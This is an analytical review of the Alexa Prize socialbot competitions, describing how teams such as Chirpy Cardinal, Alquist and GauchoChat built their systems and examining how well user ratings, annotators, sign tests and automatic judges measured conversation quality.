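score = monthly views of the article × share of links to the article that use the user's words

If the film's article gets 200,000 views a month and 70 per cent of the links to it read "Casablanca", it scores 140,000. If the city's article gets 80,000 views and 95 per cent of the links to it use the word, it scores 76,000, and the film comes first. The program normally accepts an article that scores over 10,000, but if it has just asked the user for a favourite film, it will accept a film that scores only 1,000.

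The students found matching a user's words to Wikipedia articles one of the hardest parts to build. Almost anything can have a Wikipedia article, so the program might wrongly treat "last night" as a song title.

All the response modules now receive the labelled text at the same time. Each returns either a reply or nothing. For the remark about Casablanca, the candidates might include:

- from a scripted film module, "Nice! Did you like Casablanca?"
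- from a module that discusses Wikipedia articles, "What do you find interesting about it?"
- from the text generator, "I haven't, but I'd love to. What was your favourite part?"

Each module gives its proposed reply one of five priorities. The highest is for a module that should take over the conversation, and the next is for one that is already leading it and has a good next line. Below these come modules that could start a topic but shouldn't interrupt, then weak continuations, then fallbacks. A fixed order of modules breaks ties. When a user mentions Casablanca, for example, the film module can give its reply the highest priority, and the socialbot then asks that module's question about the film.

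Some replies give the user nothing to talk about next. If the user asks to change the subject, the film module can answer "OK, no problem", but it can't suggest a new topic. The program then requests a prompt from all the modules, picks one partly at random, and adds it to the reply, in this case "What's your favorite animal?" Amazon's synthetic voice reads the result aloud.

### Early bets on content and ranking

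Sounding Board, the University of Washington's winner in 2017, depended on having interesting things to talk about. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* describes how the team collected material from the web and linked related items in a graph. When a user had heard enough about one item, the program could follow a link to another, so a chat about Casablanca might move to a story about Humphrey Bogart. The program also tracked the user's reactions and asked personality questions to help it choose topics.

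This worked less well for news articles, which are continuous text without ready-made links between points. Conversations about them tended to be shallow. After the contest, Hao Fang, a member of the team, built a prototype that turned a single article into a graph so that the socialbot could keep discussing it for several turns.

The Montreal team that built MILABOT put more effort into choosing among replies. Several neural networks supplied candidates, some by writing new text and others by finding replies in existing dialogue. The team used reinforcement learning on users' ratings to train the program that ranked these candidates. Ram and colleagues explain that such a ranker must balance pleasing the user now against a reply's longer-term benefit. For example, "I love that film" might please a Casablanca fan immediately, while a question about the ending could lead to five more good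 turns.

User ratings are hard to train a ranker on because each user gives only one for the whole conversation. Four stars after twenty turns doesn't show which of the ranker's twenty choices deserve the credit. Some teams avoided this problem by training rankers on Reddit discussions, treating the comment that actually followed as the right answer and randomly sampled comments as wrong ones. But a comment that suits a Reddit thread may sound strange in a spoken conversation. Alana, one of the 2017 socialbots, combined a ranker trained on Alexa users' ratings with another that scored replies on features its developers had chosen by hand.

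Ram and colleagues report that in 2017 combining good ways of keeping people engaged with sound response generation and context tracking led to significant improvements in user ratings. Some teams had their socialbots offer news or discuss opinions, and several tried to detect when a user was unhappy. The top teams also made extensive use of language understanding. These are comparisons across teams, so it is hard to separate the effect of a good design from the effect of a strong team, which probably did many other things well.

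Gunrock, from the University of California, Davis, did a lot to improve how socialbots understood users. It labelled what users said with a scheme designed for people talking to a chatbot, whereas earlier schemes described how people talk to each other. The team also matched names by sound, a method similar to one Stanford later used. If the speech recogniser writes "four v ferrari", the program can compare the sounds with those of known titles and find *Ford v Ferrari*. Paranjape and colleagues note that none of the top three socialbots in 2018 used neural generation, so everything Gunrock said that year came from a template or an existing text.

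### Personal conversation and neural text in 2020

Emora, Emory University's winner in 2020, was designed for personal conversation. It asked people about their lives and opinions and offered experiences of its own, mostly through dialogue the students had written. If a user mentioned Casablanca, Sounding Board might have replied with a fact about the film, while Emora was more likely to ask about the user's evening.

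That year's teams disagreed about neural generation. Athena, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and DREAM, from Moscow, saw no benefit from it, while Gunrock and Chirpy Cardinal integrated it deeply. These are four teams' experiences with different systems, and a generator that adds nothing to a socialbot with many good scripts could still help one with fewer.

Stanford's students used neural generation cautiously. They trained GPT-2 further on conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds sympathetically. The socialbot opened each discussion with a hand-written question, such as what the user planned to do that day. On each later turn, GPT-2 wrote 20 possible replies, and the program usually chose one that contained a question. If fewer than a third of the replies contained questions, the team took this as a sign that the model was not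 confident about asking anything, so the program chose a reply without a question and ended the discussion. On average, the socialbot spoke only 2.75 times in each discussion.

The students kept conversations with GPT-2 short because most became incoherent after a few turns. The model asked for information the user had already given, or confused its own remarks with the user's. It did worst when the user said very little ("okay", "I don't know"), probably because the people in its training data wrote much more.

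The scripted film module, by contrast, was reliable, but users could do little to change its course. In a regression on users' ratings, the modules with more scripted content, including those for films and the coronavirus, had larger positive associations than the less scripted ones for opinions and Wikipedia articles. The module that used GPT-2 had a negative association, but the program used it only when every other module had failed, so this doesn't show that its replies were bad.

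Even the opinions took a lot of manual work. The team collected 900,000 tweets in which people said why they liked or disliked something, then approved 1,012 of the reasons, on 109 topics, for the socialbot to use.

### Stanford's experiments on live users

Chirpy Cardinal's developers also ran tests with Alexa users to compare different ways of handling the same situation. These tests were much narrower than a contest between whole socialbots, but they make it easier to see what caused a difference.

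| Situation | What the socialbot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives an opinion | Always agreed | 58.7% wanted to keep sharing opinions |
| | Asked for the user's reason, then disagreed | 58.7% |
| | Disagreed, then let the user change its mind | 52.7% |
| The socialbot wants a new topic | Asked a question | Users named something new in 26.4% of turns |
| | Made a remark | 27.2% |
| | Made a remark, then asked a question | 32.8% |
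| The user is offensive | Asked why, using the user's name | 63.8% were offensive again |
| | Asked why, without the name | 52.0% |
| | Politely avoided the subject | 55.4% |
| | Avoided it, using the user's name | 39.1% |
| | Avoided it, using the name, and changed the topic | 34.6% |

Users were as willing to continue after the socialbot disagreed with them as after it agreed, provided that it had asked for their reasons first. This result is useful because a designer might assume that users always want agreement. Users liked a socialbot less when it disagreed and then gave in.

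Paranjape and colleagues found that users got tired of being asked to name things, and many couldn't think of an answer. If the bot first makes a remark such as "Mexico is one of my favorite places," the user has an example and a moment to think before the question.

With offensive users, the name seems to account for most of the improvement, since the effect of changing the topic was mostly within the margins of error. But using the name made matters worse when the socialbot asked for a reason. The team guesses that users then felt they had to defend themselves.

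In another test, the socialbot asked people how they were feeling. Their answers were shortest when it asked without first mentioning anybody's feelings. Answers were longer when it mentioned negative feelings than when it mentioned positive ones, and longer still when it added a story about missing its friends and finding it hard to focus.

None of these tests measured whether users rated the whole conversation higher. The team did have ratings relevant to whether being able to discuss obscure subjects was worthwhile. Conversations that touched on a less popular Wikipedia article averaged 3.88, against 3.64 for the rest. But this was not an experiment. Longer conversations have more chances to reach an obscure subject, and they also tended to get higher ratings, at least up to a point, so the difference may have little to do with obscurity.

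### Alquist's trees

The Czech team kept the same basic design for longer than most. In 2017 Alquist already organised conversations by topic and treated each one as a graph, in which the user's answer determined where it went next. *Alquist 5.0* (Kobza, Čuhel and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version with groups of dialogue trees on subjects such as sport, films and music. A component called Skimmer picked out useful facts as people talked. If a user mentioned having a dog, for example, the program stored this in her profile and did not need to ask whether she had one.

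A tree works well as long as people say what its author expected. Kobza and colleagues give the example of a socialbot that asks for a favourite ice cream flavour and gets the reply, "Vanilla. What's yours?" Because "vanilla" is one of the expected answers, the program comments on its popularity and ignores the question.

The 2021 version could call on a neural model for a single reply when a user said something unexpected. In 2023 the team let a model take over for several turns, and it did so in four situations:

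- when the user said something that the tree could not handle
- when the user asked a question, which the program found by restoring the punctuation
- after a hand-written opening, such as a fun fact
- where the tree would otherwise have said something empty, like "I see"

The program went back to the trees after a set number of turns, or earlier if the user seemed bored or asked for another topic. The team set the limit because the model tended to drift off the subject and was more likely to produce nonsense the longer it continued. In the Casablanca conversation, "Have you seen it?" would have triggered a switch to the model, and a tree would have taken over again a few turns later.

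The generator, Barista, ran two models side by side. One was a modified version of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and the other was based on Vicuna, an openly available language model. Barista used a set of rules to select a reply, and it used Vicuna's about 92 per cent of the time.

Six students who did not know which model they were talking to rated more than 800 replies from 0 to 5. About 30 per cent of the original BlenderBot 3's replies got a 4 or 5, compared with 52 per cent for Barista with an unmodified Vicuna. The team's further training of Vicuna raised this to 53 per cent at best, so most of the gain seems to have come from using Vicuna at all. There were very few raters, and they were all from the developers' own university rather than ordinary Alexa customers.

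The Czech students also switched off BlenderBot 3's long-term memory, which stores summaries of what the user has said. When they tried it, the models kept going back to topics that the conversation had already covered.

### Language models take over in 2023

All nine teams in the last contest used large language models, which could discuss far more subjects than any team could write scripts for. But these models had learned to respond to people and follow instructions, and a user who answers "yeah" gives them very little to respond to. A good socialbot has to recognize this and suggest something to talk about.

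*GauchoChat* (2023) describes a program, called the Promptist, that chooses instructions for the language model Vicuna, which writes the replies. The team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, wrote 20 instructions, including "Share a personal fact" and one to offer an empathetic and supportive response. The Promptist chooses among them based on what the user seems to want and feel. According to Johnston and colleagues, the team trained it with reinforcement learning, using user ratings as the reward. Six years earlier, MILABOT had used much the same method to choose among finished replies.

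GauchoChat also searched for material on a new topic when the current one had gone on for some time and the user was losing interest, and added what it found to Vicuna's instructions. Vicuna detected the loss of interest, generated the new topic, wrote the search query and produced the reply.

NAM, from Stevens Institute of Technology, had less central control. *From Hybrid Dialogers to Neural Responders*, by Lins, Reddy and colleagues, describes how the team switched off the usual rules for deciding which modules should answer. Every available module could respond to each remark, and rankers chose the best reply. The BlenderBot model did well with talkative users, while a smaller generator from Amazon gave better replies to people who said only "yeah" or "cool".

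The team used OpenAI's models to write artificial training conversations so that its own models could cope with many kinds of people. Some instructions specified a football coach talking to a fan, or a user who gave extremely short replies 40 per cent of the time. After the first round of training, BlenderBot correctly predicted 71 per cent of the words in the team's test conversations, up from 57 per cent. Its accuracy on the conversations that BlenderBot's developers had used fell from 57 to 39 per cent. The model had clearly learned the new style, but these figures don't measure whether people preferred it.

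Carnegie Mellon's Tartan suggests that a ranker can underuse a good model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Tartan*, thought Vicuna was probably the best of their three main models. Over one week, however, Amazon's ranker chose BlenderBot 54 per cent of the time, Amazon's own language model 25 per cent and Vicuna 21 per cent. The team suspected that Vicuna's replies were too different from the ranker's training data. Another likely cause is that the program discarded replies that took too long, and Vicuna's were sometimes very long.

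The students tried to build a better ranker by having ChatGPT score conversations from 1 to 4 and training a smaller model to copy the scores. ChatGPT's scores correlated moderately with people's (0.56 on 120 samples). But the smaller model gave a large share of real socialbot conversations the top score, so it was little help in choosing between replies.

Tartan's records also show how much can depend on the first line. About 7.6 per cent of its conversations ended straight after the greeting. The figure was 17.1 per cent for people who had asked to talk about a particular topic and 3.3 per cent for those who used the official phrase, "Open Alexa Prize". Someone who asks to discuss basketball and hears a general greeting has good reason to leave. Li and colleagues planned to have the socialbot mention the requested topic in its first line, a change that would not require a better language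 model.

### How good is the evidence for the 2023 designs?

Johnston and colleagues collect the gains that the teams reported. Most of these come from comparing one period with another, so something else that changed between the periods could explain them. In an A/B test, each user gets one of two versions during the same period, so outside events affect both.

| Change | Reported effect | What the team compared |
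|---|---|---|
| GauchoChat learned to choose prompts | Rating up by about 0.5 | Ratings before and after |
| GauchoChat began switching topics | Rating up by about 0.3 to 0.4 | Ratings before and after |
| NAM trained BlenderBot on artificial conversations | Rating up by about 0.4 to 0.5 | A reported rise after training |
| Alquist added an animated presenter | 3.24 to 3.40 on devices with screens | Different weeks |
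| Chirpy Cardinal used a language model to extend its dialogue graph | 3.59 against 3.24 | Conversations that reached the most general new parts and those that did not |
| Thaurus, from Madrid, changed its replies to toxic remarks | 3.33 against 2.95 | Relevant cases with and without the new module |
| Athena generated personal questions for users | Higher ratings and longer conversations | A 15-day A/B test |

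GauchoChat's gains are large, given that the best weekly average rating that year was about 3.5. But they are hard to interpret, because the team was improving other parts of the socialbot during the same months, and the ratings were three-day averages, which can vary a good deal by chance.

Alquist's presenter, a computer-generated woman called Alquistyna, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Kobza and colleagues report that after she appeared in her final form, the 90th-percentile duration rose from 11 minutes 8 seconds to 15 minutes 41 seconds, but the median fell from 2 minutes 6 seconds to 1 minute 14 seconds. She may have fascinated some people and put others off. But the final figures cover only one week, and the mix of users could have changed.

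Another weakness of Chirpy Cardinal's comparison is that users have to keep talking to reach the new parts of the graph, and people who keep talking are probably enjoying themselves already. The method also has advantages that do not depend on the rating. The language model wrote the material in advance, so the students could inspect and correct it before anybody heard it, and the socialbot could use it without waiting for a model to write a reply.

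Athena's result is the strongest in the table, though the team had seen no benefit from neural generation in 2020. This time the students used a large language model to write sets of personal questions and follow-ups, then trained a smaller generator on them. Producing these questions is a more limited job than carrying on a whole conversation.

The main evidence on whether scripts or language models worked better comes from the contest results. Johnston and colleagues call 2023 the first year in which socialbots with little or no hand-written conversation could compete with the rest. Two of these, GauchoChat and NAM, took the first two places with designs that would not have been competitive in 2017. But the contest compared teams rather than designs alone, and ratings were generally lower than in 2021, so the result does not show that the new socialbots were better than the best earlier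 scripted ones.

The students still wrote some things by hand. GauchoChat had 20 instructions, and NAM had a list of forbidden words and a stock of prepared lines for changing the subject. Li and colleagues wanted to remove manual work from Tartan's conversations, but they still had to write instructions for the models. They considered this acceptable because it did not involve programming each step.

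## Did user ratings measure good conversation?

Most of the gains teams reported for their 2023 designs were a few tenths of a star, and customers' ratings also helped decide who reached the finals. Two of Amazon's own studies support very different conclusions about how far to trust those ratings. In the first contest, Ram and colleagues compared customers' ratings of the fifteen socialbots with ratings from Amazon employees, more than a thousand of whom had volunteered as judges. The two groups ranked the socialbots in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). In 2021, Hu and colleagues asked outside annotators to rate 930 conversations that customers had also rated, and the correlation was 0.207.

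### Agreement on socialbots, disagreement on conversations

Both results can be right, because the first compares averages and the second compares single ratings. A customer's rating depends partly on the socialbot, but also on her mood, what she hoped to talk about, whether the speech recogniser understood her, and how readily she gives five stars. One user may give a socialbot five stars for being funny while another finds it ignorant (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018, *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*). Some of these influences raise a rating and others lower it, so over hundreds of conversations they largely cancel out.

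If two groups have the same tastes on average, and each group rates n conversations with every socialbot, the expected correlation between their averages is

correlation = b² ÷ (b² + s² ÷ n)

Here b is the standard deviation of the socialbots' true averages, and s is the standard deviation of a single socialbot's ratings. *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots* (Guo, Metallinou and colleagues, 2018) puts s at about 1.52 stars, which is so large on a five-point scale that the paper compares socialbots only by their averages. If b is 0.3, the correlation would be 0.04 with one conversation per socialbot in each group, 0.28 with ten, 0.80 with a hundred and 0.96 with 670.

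The judges of 2017 supplied about that many. Venkatesh and colleagues report over 10,000 judged conversations, or roughly 670 for each socialbot. (They describe the judges as more than 2,000 recruited Alexa users, not employees, and give the correlation as 0.93 in one place and 0.90 in another. The argument works with either figure.)

A correlation of 0.93 still leaves some doubt. With only fifteen socialbots, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.98. The socialbots of 2017 also varied widely in quality, and it is easier to agree that a good one is better than a broken one than to put the best three in order. Averaging does not remove a preference that both groups share, such as a liking for trivia quizzes. The judges also rated the socialbots lower than the customers did, with an average of 2.4 compared with 3.0.

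In 2021 the customers and annotators rated the very same conversations, which should have helped them to agree. This is how they used the scale:

| Stars | Customers' ratings | Annotators' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 73 |
| 2 | 155 | 258 |
| 3 | 168 | 368 |
| 4 | 156 | 204 |
| 5 | 311 | 27 |
| Mean | 3.37 | 2.84 |
| Standard deviation | 1.46 | 0.95 |

A third of the customers gave five stars, but the annotators did so for only 3 per cent of the conversations. So at least 284 of the 311 conversations that customers rated five stars received a lower rating from the annotator. Customers also gave about twice as many one-star ratings as the annotators did. The annotators put two in five conversations in the middle of the scale, as people tend to do when they grade an experience that was not their own.

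With a correlation of 0.207, one set of ratings explains only about 4 per cent of the variance in the other. The customers were not necessarily wrong, because if the aim is an enjoyable chat, the customer is the best judge of whether she enjoyed it, though an annotator can better judge whether the replies made sense. But a developer can learn very little about the quality of a particular conversation from a single rating, so the several teams that trained their programs on single ratings needed a great many of them.

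### How many ratings does a comparison need?

The spread of customers' ratings also determines how small a difference between two socialbots anyone can detect. For a difference d to reach the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, each socialbot needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 × s ÷ d)²

rated conversations. With the 2021 standard deviation of 1.46 and a difference of 0.1 stars, that gives

n = 2 × (1.96 × 1.46 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 1,640

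With this number, an observed difference of 0.1 just passes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1, a team would need about 3,350 rated conversations with each version. Larger differences require far fewer conversations, and 180 with each version are enough for an observed difference of 0.3 to pass.

Amazon collected hundreds of thousands of ratings in 2017, enough to compare socialbots quite precisely over a whole semifinal. A student team that tested a new opening line for three days had fewer ratings, so its comparison was less precise. The best weekly averages in 2021 and 2023 were 3.56 and 3.50, and each would need to be based on about 4,600 ratings for the difference to be statistically significant.

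The finals had far fewer conversations. In 2017, three judges each scored six conversations per finalist, for a total of 18 scores. If those scores were independent and varied as much as the annotators' did in 2021, two finalists would have to be 0.62 apart to pass the threshold. The scores were not independent, because all three judges would mark down the same bad conversation, so the required margin was probably wider. But the same judges scored every finalist, which cancels out some of the differences in strictness.

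Later panels were larger, but the finalists' scores could still be very close. First and third place in 2021 were 0.12 apart, a gap that would take about 480 independent scores per finalist to confirm. Emora's lead of 0.64 in 2020 is more convincing. A panel is better suited to testing whether a socialbot can keep a willing partner interested for twenty minutes, a length of conversation that ordinary customers rarely attempted. It can also identify an exceptional entry, but the order of the others may be largely luck.

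Researchers outside Amazon had the same problem. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) compared four chatbots using 100 conversations with each. They calculated that this gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 on a five-point scale, and warned that their results could be inconclusive where the true differences were small.

### What the stars recorded

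More ratings reduce random error, but they still measure only what people were asked. Alexa asked customers how they felt about "speaking with this socialbot again". Someone could enjoy a chat and not want another, or be annoyed by half the replies and want to try again out of curiosity. The 2017 judges were asked how coherent and engaging the conversation was, which may be one reason their ratings were lower. Johnston and colleagues at Amazon warn against comparing socialbot ratings with those from the company's contests for other kinds of program, because customers in those contests were asked a different question.

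Venkatesh and colleagues count millions of conversations in 2017 but only hundreds of thousands of ratings, so most conversations probably went unrated. A customer who walks away irritated leaves no rating. If bored people are less likely to rate, the average is too high, and a socialbot that drives people away quickly may benefit most from the missing ratings.

Customers who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice gave lower ratings, averaging 2.8 compared with 3.0 for all customers. Venkatesh and colleagues treat these frequent users as better calibrated because they had an idea of what to expect. They could also notice things that a first-time user could not, such as a socialbot telling the same story every time.

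Guo and colleagues measured this kind of repetition by counting the distinct topic words, such as names of films and politicians, that each of the six best-rated socialbots used over a month. One used 904 and repeated each about 21 times on average, while another used 3,022 and repeated each about 9 times. The more repetitive socialbot had the slightly higher rating, 3.13 against 3.06. Because Amazon assigned customers at random among fifteen socialbots, most people talked to any one of them at most a few times. This was a fair way to run the contest, but it hid repetition that would matter a great deal to someone who talked to the same socialbot every day.

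Personality affects ratings too. Hu and colleagues built an experimental socialbot that offered users a fictional story designed to reveal how agreeable and extraverted they were. Agreeable people gave higher ratings, while extraversion made no detectable difference. People who chose to hear the story were also more agreeable than average and gave higher ratings. Random assignment spreads such people evenly among competing socialbots, so this does little harm to a ranking. It is a bigger problem when comparing users who chose a feature with users who didn't.

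Customers' expectations also changed from year to year. Collecting more ratings does not correct for this, so Amazon kept a previous winner running for comparison.

Amazon's other main measure, duration, doesn't require users to answer a question. Hu and colleagues call the 90th-percentile duration a strong proxy for how long a socialbot can keep a dedicated partner interested, but it describes only the keenest users. Paranjape and colleagues report that in 2020 the median conversation with Chirpy Cardinal lasted 2 minutes 16 seconds, while the 90th percentile was over 12 minutes.

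Long conversations tended to go with high ratings in 2017. Across the fifteen socialbots, Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between the average number of turns and the average rating. The correlation was higher, at 0.707, for the average number of consecutive turns a socialbot could spend on one subject. A user who talks about music for six turns is probably enjoying it, but one who goes through six subjects in six turns may still be looking for something the socialbot can discuss. Venkatesh and colleagues examined whether misunderstandings were lengthening conversations and concluded from a random sample that the effect was negligible.

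### Two socialbots, one user

By 2023 Amazon was also comparing socialbots with a sign test, which uses ratings only from customers who have rated both socialbots. Johnston and colleagues used it because they considered average ratings noisy and subject to several biases. For example, the steps between stars may not be equal, and the difference between four and five stars may mean much more to one person than to another.

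The test averages each customer's ratings for each of the two socialbots, then records only which socialbot she rated higher. A customer who gave them 5 and 4 counts the same as one who gave them 2 and 1, so generous and harsh raters have equal influence.

Suppose 200 customers rated socialbots A and B differently, and 116 of them preferred A. If the two were equally good, about 100 should prefer each, with a standard deviation of

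√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07

The result is 16 above the expected number, or 2.26 standard deviations. A gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so A is probably better liked.

The sign test leaves out everyone who talked to only one of the two socialbots. That leaves returning users, who tend to be stricter than the rest. The test can't show whether one socialbot is slightly better or far better than the other, or whether either is any good. It also misses preferences that star ratings are too coarse to record. In five user studies by Venkatesh and colleagues, people often gave several socialbots the same score even though they had a clear order of preference. Amazon used the sign test as one of several inputs. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, later avoided ties in star ratings by asking people which of two answers they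 preferred.

Direct comparison doesn't always work better than ratings. Finch and colleagues had outsiders read pairs of complete conversations and choose the better one on eight qualities, such as relevance and consistency. With equal numbers of conversations, these choices mostly revealed fewer differences among the four chatbots than ratings from 1 to 5. Comparing two long conversations between other people and chatbots, on different subjects, is probably harder than saying which of two partners you liked.

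### Combining measures and predicting stars

In 2017 Amazon also tried to build a broader score. It measured the socialbots in about ten ways and gave each one a point for every measure on which it came within the margin of error of the leaders. Venkatesh and colleagues report how several of the individual measures, and the combined score, correlated with customers' average ratings:

| Measure | Correlation with customers' ratings |
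|---|---|
| Share of replies that were wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate | −0.88 |
| Median duration | 0.81 |
| Turns in a row on one subject | 0.73 |
| Range of subjects covered | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Number of different topic words | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Combined score | 0.66 |

Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that the combined score could stand in for user ratings. This is hard to accept, because the error rate alone matches those ratings more closely. The combined score also included ratings from frequent users, which guaranteed some of the agreement.

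A better justification for the combined score is that variety and breadth are worth having even if customers who visit once don't give higher ratings for them. But then a high correlation with customers' ratings is the wrong test. A measure that matched the ratings perfectly would add nothing to them, and where the two disagree, we can't tell from the correlation which is right.

Amazon also trained a program to predict the rating of a single conversation. It used 60,000 rated conversations and took account of the words each side used, how far the socialbot's replies repeated the user's words, the length of the conversation and the socialbot's average response time. The predictions had a correlation of 0.352 with the real ratings. The typical error was 1.34 stars, compared with about 1.5 for guessing the average every time.

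That is a small improvement, and it explains about 12 per cent of the variance, about as much as the later attempt to apply PARADISE to a socialbot. Yet the program came closer to customers' ratings than the human annotators did in 2021, though the comparison is rough because the conversations came from different years. This may be because the program was trained on customers' ratings, while the annotators applied their own standards. Neither could detect much of what decides a rating, such as the user's mood, because it does not appear in the conversation.

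### Errors that users let pass

Another approach is to examine individual replies, as See and Manning (2021) did for Chirpy Cardinal's neural text generator in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*. They checked 100 randomly chosen replies for errors such as repetition, ignoring the user, or referring to things nobody had mentioned, and found at least one error in 53 of them. Users complained, tried to change the subject or otherwise showed dissatisfaction in their next remark after only 8 of those 53 replies.

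Some users were very patient. When the socialbot seemed not to understand what cleaning a room involved, one explained that you pick things up and put them away. Users who didn't complain weren't necessarily satisfied, and a team that counted complaints would have missed most of the errors.

Users sometimes complained even when the socialbot had made no error. Some people reacted to "What are you up to today?" by asking whether it was spying on them, while others talked freely about their feelings. Users were also more likely to be offensive if an earlier complaint had gone unanswered, even when the latest reply was good. They tolerated repetition less than any other error, and it raised the likelihood of six of the eight kinds of dissatisfaction that See and Manning tracked.

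They then trained a model to predict, before the socialbot spoke, whether a reply would dissatisfy the user. Its predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the signs of dissatisfaction that an automatic classifier found in users' next remarks. The model relied more on how the conversation had been going than on the reply itself, and its scores were not significantly related to whether the reply contained an error.

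Even so, it was useful for choosing among possible replies at the same point in a conversation. In 270 cases, an evaluator who did not know which reply was which preferred the model's choice 46.3 per cent of the time and a random alternative 35.6 per cent, with no preference in the rest. The experiment had only one evaluator, but it shows that a poor predictor of satisfaction can still improve a socialbot.

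Finch and colleagues wanted labels that different people would apply in the same way. Their method, ABC-Eval, replaces questions like "How relevant was this chatbot, from 1 to 5?" with yes-or-no questions about every reply, such as whether it ignored what the user just said, contradicted something the chatbot said earlier, or got a fact wrong. The full study used 16 such labels. Annotators first practised on three prepared conversations, with corrections after each, and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the last.

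The test used 400 typed conversations between students and four chatbots, including Emora. Annotators agreed more on most of the yes-or-no labels than on ratings or comparisons. Together, the labels also better explained how highly the students rated their own conversations. Replies that violated common sense were among the strongest signs of a bad conversation, and the chatbots produced them in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of turns. Whether a chatbot supplied facts made little difference to how much the students liked the conversation.

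Applying the final set of labels to a conversation took a median of 15.2 minutes, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight scales. Finch and colleagues think a simple rating may be the most economical and robust measure of overall quality, and recommend the labels for finding out what a chatbot does badly. That seems right for the Alexa Prize too. A team could see from its average customer rating that its socialbot had fallen behind, but it had to read the conversations to learn why.

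### Automatic judges

A program that could judge conversations would save all this work. Early methods, borrowed from machine translation, counted how many words a reply shared with a stored human reply. Venkatesh and colleagues cite research showing that these scores had little or no correlation with human judgements of dialogue.

In ConvAI2, a 2018 competition for chatbots that had to converse in the role of an invented person, automatic tests and human ratings put different entries first. The tests measured how well a program predicted a real person's next reply, whether it could pick that reply from a list, and how many words its own reply shared with the person's. An entry from the company Hugging Face did best on these tests, but people who chatted with the finalists preferred one called Lost in Conversation, giving it about 3.1 out of 4 against about 2.7 for Hugging Face's.

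By 2023 the Alexa Prize teams had language models that could assess a reply without comparing it to a stored answer. Johnston and colleagues describe InstructEval, from Virginia Tech, which scored replies separately for qualities such as fluency, coherence and politeness. On a standard set of conversations, it reproduced human judgements as well as or better than other automatic methods, including one that prompted much larger language models. Amazon also gave the teams a classifier that checked users' remarks for signs that the user had not understood, had lost interest, or was accusing the socialbot of repeating itself. Amazon's own rating predictor combined these signs with the emotion in the user's voice and the speech recogniser's confidence, neither of which appears in a transcript.

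Researchers usually test an automatic judge by checking whether it agrees with human annotators, and language models have become good at that. But in the 2021 data, a program that matched the annotators perfectly would still have had a correlation of only 0.207 with the customers' ratings. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, the latest from 2025, in which outside annotators misread what speakers felt. It therefore uses conversations in which ChatGPT users themselves marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and tests whether a program can detect that dissatisfaction from the user's next message.

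About 17.8 per cent of the 824 messages followed a dissatisfying reply. The programs scored each message for signs of dissatisfaction, and the researchers measured how precisely high scores identified the messages that followed dissatisfying replies. Random scoring would get 17.8 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 25.9 per cent when given only the user's message and 19.9 per cent when also given the preceding reply, apparently because it then treated ordinary changes of subject as complaints. A much smaller model, trained on a few hundred examples, got 33.1 per cent.

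The users were mostly asking for help with a task, the data set is small, and GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models. A better model would probably do better, but the message may not contain all the information it needs. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile for an Apple Watch shop, received one, and typed "SHORTER". The user had marked the reply as dissatisfying, but a satisfied user who wanted a shorter version could have typed the same word.

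## Why did open-ended dialogue advance so slowly in these competitions?

The simplest explanation for the slow progress, which also covers the Loebner Prize, is that the teams had no program that could write a sensible reply to almost any remark. Better ratings would have helped the teams of 2017 learn which socialbots people liked, but would not have given them such a program. Other possible causes are speech recognition errors, slow replies, the scoring, restrictions on data, Amazon's caution about offending customers, and the goal the competitions set.

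### Weak language models

People can bring up anything in a chat, so a program needs either a stored reply or the ability to compose a new one. Before about 2020, programs that composed their own replies usually lost track of the conversation within a few turns. Most entrants therefore relied on material people had written in advance, but a good script about films didn't help when a user wanted to talk about fashion.

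A 2018 experiment suggests how weak the alternatives were. The team behind Alana removed some of the modules that proposed its replies and measured the effect on its average rating. Khatri and colleagues report that removing ELIZA, a rule-based module in the style of Weizenbaum's 1966 program, had the largest effect. ELIZA helped Alana's ratings more than the ability to find remarks on Reddit or follow links between related facts. Two years later, Gabriel and colleagues still thought that neural response generation needed more research before socialbots could fully adopt it in live conversation.

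Free conversation required a capable language model, but having one was not enough to make a good socialbot. In 2023 all nine Alexa Prize teams had large language models, yet ratings were generally lower than in 2021. One likely reason is that the teams could not use the strongest models of the day to talk to customers. Amazon allowed socialbots to call outside services only if they shared no customer conversations with another company, which would seem to exclude any model that ran only on its owner's servers, as the ones behind ChatGPT did. The teams mostly ran smaller, openly available models such as Vicuna, and Johnston and colleagues report that the socialbots still had trouble discussing current events, giving opinions and showing a personality.

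The explanation fits the Loebner Prize at least as well as the Alexa Prize. Nearly all Loebner winners relied on templates, even though entrants did not have to work with a speech recogniser or protect a company's customers. The explanation matters much less for Communicator, whose systems only had to collect the details of a trip.

### Mishearing

Alexa Prize teams received only Amazon's transcription of what a customer said. If the transcription had the wrong film title, the socialbot would talk about the wrong film, however good its language model was.

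Speech recognition improved quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that by late 2018 the word error rate was 55 per cent lower than at the start of the programme and 30 per cent lower than at the end of the 2017 contest (their introduction says 25 per cent). Errors on words tied to a topic, such as the names of films and bands, had fallen by 34 per cent since the start and by 26 per cent since the end of 2017.

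These figures also show roughly what happened during the first contest. If word errors ended up at 45 per cent of their original level, and that was 70 per cent of the level at the end of 2017, then the level at the end of 2017 was

0.45 ÷ 0.70 = 0.64

of the original. Word errors had therefore fallen by about 36 per cent in the first year. The same calculation for topic words gives a fall of only 11 per cent, so most of the improvement on names came in 2018. Amazon published no absolute rates, so it is impossible to tell whether the recogniser was still getting one word in twenty wrong or one in five.

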